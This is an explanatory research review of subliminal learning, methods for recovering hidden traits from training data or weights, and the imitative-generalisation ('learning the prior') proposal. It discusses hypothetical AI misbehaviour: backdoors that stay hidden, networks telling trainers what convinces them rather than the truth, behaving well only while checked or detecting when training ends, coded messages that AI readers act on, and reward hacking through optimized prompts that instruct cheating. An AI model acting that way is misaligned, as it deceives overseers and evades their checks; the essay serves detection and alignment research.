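A gain of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Repeating the experiment for 30 animals and 30 cities, with five base models and several kinds of training data, gave 900 results. In 678 of them (75%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, when the teacher's favourite was "emerald", the student's probability of answering "green" gained more than its probability of answering "emerald".

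This count probably exaggerates the confusion between similar traits, because it includes changes unrelated to the teacher's preference. The base model gave "blue" 88.5% of its probability among the 30 colours. Early in training, "blue" lost probability with 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours gained. A colour that rises regardless of the teacher's preference can easily overtake the teacher's favourite. But when Zhao and Zhong subtracted the averages for each teacher and each answer, similar traits still gained more than dissimilar ones in all 30 combinations of model, data and type of trait.

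This table covers the student whose teacher favoured vermilion. It gives the student's final probabilities, as shares of the total for the 30 colours, and its gains over a student trained on neutral numbers.

| Answer | Gain | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10.89 | 17% |
| Scarlet | 6.21 | 83% |
| Vermilion | 0.16 | 0.0014% |

Someone who tested whether this student loved vermilion would conclude that nothing had changed. The table also shows why gains and final probabilities should be reported separately. A gain multiplies an answer's earlier probability, so the answer with the largest gain may still not be the most likely.

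The student gains that Zhao and Zhong reported provide an independent test of the proposed mechanisms. The researchers added each teacher's prompt vector to the base model and recorded which answers became more likely. Across twelve settings, these changes in likelihood had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the students' gains. Three measures based on entangled tokens did much worse, at −0.13 to 0.44. This favours the steering account, although a correlation doesn't prove that the vector causes the transfer.

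Students may also pick up a teacher's topic more than its preference. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers told to *hate* cats. Asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. But students of teachers told to hate owls or crimson almost never named them as a favourite.

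A test of the finished student can miss a preference that appeared earlier in training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, measured animal preferences throughout training in five models and found that some rose sharply and then fell. On number data, the probability of the target animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points during training, and by as much as 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. A penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities, which was strongest at the start of training, cut the average rise to 0.2 points.

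### Recovering the teacher's prompt from the data

All these tests depend on knowing which animal or colour to ask about, but an inspector who suspects a hidden trait usually doesn't know what it is. Three recent methods, each with different requirements, try to find it.

| Method | Training data | Base model's weights | Student's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
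| Egan and colleagues | Several datasets from one teacher | Yes | Yes, one student per dataset |
| Amjith and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

Hu and colleagues search for a system prompt that would explain the data. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the prompt fixed and adjusts the weights until the teacher's answers become probable. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the prompt. As in ordinary training, the expected loss is a constant plus a KL divergence, here between the answers under the teacher's prompt and those under a candidate prompt. The loss is lowest for the prompt the teacher actually had, and under mild conditions no other prompt does as well. This assumes unlimited, unfiltered data and a perfect search, neither of which is available. Hu and colleagues approximate the search with a method called SALVE:

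1. They train a "soft prompt", a sequence of 128 vectors in place of words, to make the data as probable as possible.
2. They ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words.
3. They build up the text one sentence at a time, and at each step keep the four versions that best predict a sample of the data.

They tested SALVE five times on each of four datasets, written by Qwen2.5-7B teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls.

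| Prompt | Loss on new numbers | Names the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own prompt | 0.410 | (not applicable) |
| No prompt | 0.523 | (not applicable) |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also puts vectors into words | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA, which searches over tokens directly | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |

GBDA's prompts were gibberish, yet they closed 63% of the gap between having no prompt and having the right one. SALVE closed 76%. A prompt can therefore predict the data fairly well without identifying the trait, even though the theory gives only one perfect answer. Asking the model to put the vectors into words makes the difference, because it in effect adds a prior in favour of prompts that someone might write.

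SALVE also identified the teacher's preferred animal from data that hardly changed the preferences of two Llama models in ordinary subliminal learning. The Llama students did acquire the teacher's preferences when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the system prompt or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. A positive result from SALVE is therefore evidence that the data carries a trait, but it doesn't establish whether a particular student will acquire it.

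The best evidence on false positives comes from preference data. Hu and colleagues used Logit-Linear Selection to pick 25,000 preference pairs that would make models sycophantic or malicious. They ran SALVE three times for each of five models, recovering a prompt each time. One language model then guessed from each prompt how the trained model's behaviour would change, and another judged the guesses. For almost every model, at least one of the three prompts led to the right guess most of the time. When the pairs were chosen at random, the success rate was nearly always close to zero.

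The recovered prompts can contain invented details. One for the sycophancy data included a promise to give only compliments, followed by a confession of being "very judgmental about carbs". An inspector who didn't already know the trait would have to decide which part reflected it. Running the search several times should help, since an invented detail is less likely to recur than the real trait.

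### Comparing updates from several datasets

Egan and colleagues rely on the fact that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes, whereas each task teaches its own skills. They have one teacher produce datasets for several tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and subtract the base weights from each copy. They then look for a direction that all these weight updates share to about the same extent. Their estimate is

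$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\,\bar{\Delta}$$

where Δ̄ is the average update and *S* records how much the updates vary, and vary together, across tasks. If two directions vary independently, this amounts to dividing each direction's average by its variance. Suppose three updates contain 1.05, 1.05 and 0.90 units of a trait, and 2, 8 and 5 units of a skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average update points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.005 and 6. After the division, the trait has a weight of 200 and the skill a weight of 0.83.

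Egan and colleagues tried this on ten tasks and nine animals with Qwen2.5-7B. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks and removed it from that task's update. In their main examples, owls and butterflies on five tasks, they could always find a removal strength that eliminated the preference without harming task performance. So the direction is clearly related to the animal.

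Identifying the animal is harder. Egan and colleagues suggest exaggerating the edit until the trait becomes obvious. When they subtracted about five to eight times the amount present, the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Larger edits produced nonsense. Although subtracting more than the amount present reverses the trait's direction, the model named the animal as both its favourite and its least favourite, which suggests that the direction represents the animal more than the liking for it.

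They don't report how often someone who didn't know the animal could name it from these answers, so the method has no success rate to compare with SALVE's 18 out of 20. They also didn't test it on a teacher without a trait, which matters because, as they acknowledge, the method always returns some direction. Nine updates in a space of about 20 million dimensions will almost always have a direction along which all nine agree exactly, whether or not the teacher had a trait. The direction could also reflect a harmless habit that the teacher shows in every task, such as giving short answers.

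The proof that the method finds the trait assumes that the trait varies much less across tasks than any shared skill does. An inspector can't check this assumption without already knowing the trait. Egan and colleagues reply that a trait that transfers unevenly is less of a threat, because the student won't show it reliably. I don't find this very reassuring. A backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger) is dangerous because it stays hidden most of the time. Egan and colleagues leave such traits to future work.

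### Reading words from a single weight update

Amjith and colleagues need only one student and its base model. Their *weight lens* looks up which words lie closest to the student's changes. They first find a direction for each candidate word in the base model, by comparing its activations for the word with its average activations for the other candidates. A LoRA update to a matrix, Δ*W*, determines what the student adds to its activations. The score for word *w* is

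$$s(w) = \sum_{m} \lVert \hat\tau_w^{\top} \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

where τ̂ is the word's direction and *m* runs over the matrices that write to the activations. If an update could only add multiples of the "owl" direction, "owl" would get the highest possible score, and words with unrelated directions would score zero. Because of the squaring, the score is the same whether the student moves towards a word or away from it.

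Amjith and colleagues tested 30 students whose teachers preferred owls, cats, eagles, crimson, teal or purple. When the weight lens ranked 12,688 English words for each student, the teacher's favourite came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. The other six were near misses, with "kitten" first for the five cat students and "turquoise" first for one teal student. Questioning the students worked much less well. Ranking 30 answer options by how much their log-probability had risen put the favourite first for only 5 students, while the weight lens put it first for 25. For example, "hawk" had gained more log-probability than "eagle", as expected from Zhao and Zhong's results.

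Like the comparison of updates, the lens ranks something first even when a student has no trait. To account for this, Amjith and colleagues trained ten neutral students and measured how far each word's score stood out from its usual range. This separated all 54 students with a trait from the neutral ones. An inspector would need to train similar neutral students, which takes more work than reading a single update but doesn't require the original data.

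The lens mostly failed when the teacher hated its topic. For 19 students of such teachers, the right word never reached the top ten, and its median rank was 1,033. Words like "coward" and "stressful" came first instead. A modified version that removed each top word's direction before looking for the next found the hated thing within 20 words for 10 of the 19 students. Offering phrases such as "hate owl" put the right phrase first for 11, but the inspector must guess the category in advance.

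Every successful reading so far has been of a concrete concept that the teacher got from a system prompt, such as an animal, a colour, a pattern or an art style. Amjith and colleagues haven't yet tried the lens on traits like a tendency to flatter users or to trust one group of people more than another, which may not lie close to any single word.

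## Proposals to write a learned prior in human language

SALVE and the weight lens look for words that describe what training has already done to a model. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed that training should instead produce a text for people to judge, and that later predictions should be based on that text. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021).

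### Why a network's own prior might be the wrong one

The usual way to forecast with a neural network is to train it on past questions with known answers, then run it on questions about the coming years. Many rules fit the old answers equally well, so the network's inductive bias determines which of them it learns. Christiano calls this bias a prior and considers it the wrong one, because it may be nothing like the beliefs of a thoughtful person who had studied the same data.

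*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a technical critique of the proposal, explains why this could be dangerous as well as inefficient. A network could learn to report what is true or to give whatever answer its trainers would find most convincing. The two rules score about the same on questions the trainers can check. Christiano suspects that the second is simpler to learn, since it involves only things that people can verify. Barnes says in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that errors in the training data also favor the second rule, because when a trainer has marked a wrong answer as right, a network that predicts the trainer's judgment scores higher than an honest one.

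A network might also pursue an unrelated goal and predict well only because good predictions serve that goal. It might then stop predicting well once nobody could check its answers.

Both dangers are hypothetical, and the claim about simplicity is informal. A network would need a detailed model of its trainers to predict what they find convincing, and that model may not be simple. The more modest claim, that a good score on the old questions can't show which rule the network learned, is harder to dispute.

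### How the scheme works

Call the text *z*, an old question *x* and its known answer *y*. The scheme looks for the text with the highest value of

$$\log P(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, z)$$

The first term is how plausible people find the text before they see any data. The second is how well people predict the old answers when they take the text as true. In Barnes's version the procedure is as follows:

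1. Ask people how plausible various texts are, and train a model to predict their judgements.
2. Show people a text and an old question, ask how likely each answer would be if the text were true, and train a model to predict these judgements too.
3. Use the two models to search for the text with the highest score. During the search, keep collecting human judgements about the texts under consideration, and retrain both models on them.
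4. Give the winning text to people and have them answer a random sample of the new questions.
5. Train a final model to imitate those answers, and use it on the remaining new questions.

Every model here imitates people on cases like the ones it was trained on. In step 4, people themselves generalise from the old questions to the new ones, hence the name *imitative generalisation*.

If the answers are independent given the text, then by Bayes' rule the score is the log of the text's posterior probability plus a constant. *Notes on Learning the Prior* therefore describes the scheme as a search for the single most probable text. Christiano and Barnes both also wanted the text to express uncertainty, such as a range for how fast a disease spreads. For that case, Barnes replaces the plausibility term with one based on the KL divergence between the beliefs expressed in the text and people's prior,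 and writes that the result is exactly the correct Bayesian update.

That depends on how people handle the uncertainty. Suppose they think a coin lands on heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and then 70 of 100 tosses are heads. By Bayes' rule, the 90% coin is now almost certain. But if people predict each toss separately by averaging over the two possibilities, the 90% coin has a probability of only about 75% in the winning text, because averaging with that weight predicts heads with 70% probability on every toss. To get the exact update, they would have to average the logarithms of the two coins' probabilities, which people don't normally do when making predictions.

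### Huskies and snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photos of dogs. The people who label them know what dogs look like but can't tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the old photos stands on snow, while some huskies in the new photos stand on grass. Consider two candidate texts:

- **Wolf text:** "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf."
- **Snow text:** "If the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, the dog is a husky."

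Suppose people give the wolf text a plausibility of one in a thousand and the snow text one in a million. If both texts predict the old labels equally well, as in Barnes's example, the wolf text scores higher by the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9, regardless of the number of photos.

The accidental feature could also fit better, since snow is easier to spot than a wolfish face. If people give the right label 95% probability on each photo with the snow text and 90% with the wolf text, the snow text gains an advantage of log(0.95/0.90), or 0.054, per photo.

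| Old photos | Score of wolf text | Score of snow text | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −17.4 | −18.9 | Wolf |
| 200 | −28.0 | −24.1 | Snow |
| 1,000 | −112.3 | −65.1 | Snow |

The human prior gives the wolf text a fixed advantage, but the snow text overtakes it after 128 photos, and more photos of the same kind make the outcome worse. One informative photo can reverse this. If one of the 200 photos shows a husky on grass, and people using the snow text give "husky" a probability of 1% for that photo, the snow text's score falls to −28.6 and the wolf text wins again.

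A longer description that mentions the husky's face markings could also score higher than the snow text. Suppose it raises the probability of the right label to 96% and has a plausibility of one in 100,000. It would then score −19.7 on 200 photos, more than both earlier texts. The snow text may therefore have the higher score only because the search hasn't yet found a good enough description of huskies.

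A more troublesome candidate, which Barnes raises on AXRP, is an instruction to copy the output of some large neural network. If that network assigns 99.9% probability to the right label on each of 1,000 photos, people would have to find the instruction 10⁴⁵ times less plausible than the wolf text to keep it from being chosen. If a readable text reached 99.5%, a factor of about 55 would be enough. A sensible prior can therefore favor a readable text over the opaque instruction only if the readable text predicts nearly as well.

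Plausibility is hard to put a number on, because few people can tell one in a million from one in ten million. Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts is more plausible and fitting a scale to their choices. These comparisons rank texts well, but the scheme also needs the size of the gap in plausibility between them. If the fitted scale halved the gap between the wolf text and the snow text, the snow text would take the lead after 64 photos instead of 128.

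### Texts too long for anyone to read

A description of dog breeds fits on a few pages, but everything a modern network has learned would not. Barnes imagines a blind person labeling photos from written instructions, which would need to explain how to find edges and shapes pixel by pixel. On AXRP she gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Writing down what it has learned would be hopelessly inefficient, and nobody would understand the result.

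Christiano proposes letting AI systems help people use a text the size of a library. In a debate, for example, two systems argue for different answers and quote passages that support them, and a person decides between them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes this as reasonable for predictions, since someone labelling a photo of a dog needs only the passages about similar dogs. The plausibility of the text is harder to judge because it concerns the whole text at once.

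If a text makes 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. But real statements overlap. Geoffrey Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), considers four rewordings of the claim that huskies look like wolves. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is also 90%. Adding the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also at 90%, lowers the chance that all five are true to 81%. Sorting the statements into separate groups doesn't solve the problem, because a language model could produce a long series of sentences that gradually changes from huskies to tomatoes.

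Irving hoped that the probability of a whole text could be worked out from judgements about a few statements at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this isn't possible in general. The statements "the result is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" each have a probability of 1/2. The probability that any two of them are both true is 1/4, and so is the probability that all three are true. Replacing the last statement with "it is 2 or 3" leaves the probabilities for single statements and pairs the same, but all three can no longer be true at once. A dishonest debater could therefore quote accurate figures for every pair and still mislead the judge about the whole.

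In the same document, Rohin Shah proposes that two systems debate the text's probability. If one puts it at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁴, they split the text in half, find where they disagree, and repeat until the dispute concerns a single sentence. Irving objects that this relies on the same assumption, because the person at the end considers only one or two statements. He thinks the assumption could still be useful if researchers understood where it fails and left a safety margin, but he isn't sure the scheme works.

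A neural network with written labels on its parts could also replace the text. Barnes imagines labels such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People would judge whether the labelled structure makes sense, and be suspicious if the husky detector took its input only from a snow detector. Wrong labels should lower the score, because people who relied on them would make bad predictions.

Christiano later thought that *z* would have to resemble the structure of an ordinarily trained network, and Irving also thinks this is likely. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the scheme may then become microscope AI, Chris Olah's proposal to study what a network has learned and use that knowledge without running the network. I think this is the most serious difficulty, because the scheme was meant to avoid deciphering a trained network, yet for complicated subjects it seems to need a way to decipher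 one.

### Hidden messages and bad judges

A search that rewards good predictions might fill the text with patterns that help a network but are meaningless to people. The gibberish prompts that Hu and colleagues found for owl-loving teachers show that such texts exist. Christiano replies that the text is used only to help people predict. The network in step 2 is trained to predict what people would say, not to give the right answer, so a coded message helps only if people can act on it.

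This reply is good but incomplete. During the search, a strange string could cause the network to mispredict what people would say, which is one reason to keep collecting new judgements. The solution is less clear once AI assistants read the text for people, since the assistants might respond to a code that people can't see.

People may also be poor judges of plausibility, and scientists have often found implausible things to be true. The reply in the discussion under Barnes's post is that science changes minds through data, which the scheme includes, and that people who trust a network's prior more than their own are free to adopt it. The husky example supports the point about data, since 128 photos overcame odds of 1,000 to 1, though unfortunately in favour of the snow text. A prior strong enough to resist accidental patterns will also resist surprising truths, and people can only distinguish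 the two with more varied data.

People can't read billions of examples, so they can't directly report their posterior, which is what they would conclude from the data. In this scheme, they answer questions about one text or one example at a time, and a computer adds up the answers.

Another suggestion is to train a network to explain its predictions, and to penalize it for explanations that look suspicious. But nothing forces the explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated priors already seemed to differ from the ones it used. In imitative generalisation, people use the text to make the predictions, so a text that leaves out something important scores lower.

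Christiano argues that the final network's own inductive bias doesn't bring the original problem back, because the network trains on a random sample of the questions it will face, so its average performance on them can be checked. This check can still miss rare failures. Suppose a network trains on *N* answers, then answers 10*N* questions, and each answer has a 1 in 10*N* chance of being disastrous. The network has a 90% chance of giving no disastrous answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that real questions change over time, so a network might be able to tell when training has ended.

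### What researchers have built

In 2021 Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work". Researchers have since built systems that share parts of the design, but apparently no one has built all of it.

In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) combined written hypotheses with a human prior on a small scale. In one task, people see a few numbers from a hidden set and rate whether other numbers belong to it. Ellis had a language model propose up to 100 descriptions of the set, such as "powers of two", and translate each into a program that lists the matching numbers up to 100. Ellis then weighted the descriptions by Bayes' rule. Apart from a small allowance for errors, the likelihood of each example under a description is 1 divided by the size of the set it describes.

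The prior matters here for the same reason as with the huskies. Given the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, the description "exactly these four numbers" fits about nine times better than "powers of two", which covers seven numbers. Ellis fitted a prior to the average ratings of eight people, and the system then predicted held-out ratings very closely. But this prior is inferred from how people generalize, not from their opinion of each description. A program also calculates how well each hypothesis fits, and every hypothesis is short enough to read at a glance. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) is less closely related. It uses a language model to turn a user's plain-language description of a problem into formal probabilistic models.

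The closest recent work is *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), which improved a model's performance by rewriting its system prompt and leaving its weights unchanged. A stronger model, such as GPT-5.2, read the answers and rewards of Qwen3-30B-A3B and proposed revised prompts, and the search kept those that raised the reward. In one of the three tests, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that played the same role as the snow. The hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward only by following it.

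Prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the trick in plain English, and did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions to cheat, cheating fell and performance on the intended task improved. But they told that model which trick to remove, and in most runs they had also asked the stronger model to look for such tricks. Finding and removing the instructions would be harder for an inspector who didn't know what to expect.

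The reward corresponds to the second term of Christiano's score, but the search has no term for human plausibility. Deleting suspicious instructions afterwards is a rough substitute. A model also applies the text in place of a person, so phrases can affect it in ways a reader wouldn't expect. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a post about the same work, describes a few cases where leftover phrases still caused some cheating after the main instructions were removed. In two of the three tests, no prompt achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning, so the competitiveness problem appears even on fairly simple tasks.

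A reader commented on the post in June 2026 that the method closely resembles imitative generalisation, and said they didn't know of any experiments on the original idea. An experiment would be fairly easy to run with the hinted questions. Researchers could add people's plausibility ratings to the reward during the search, have people use the winning text to answer new questions, and check whether their answers still follow the hints.
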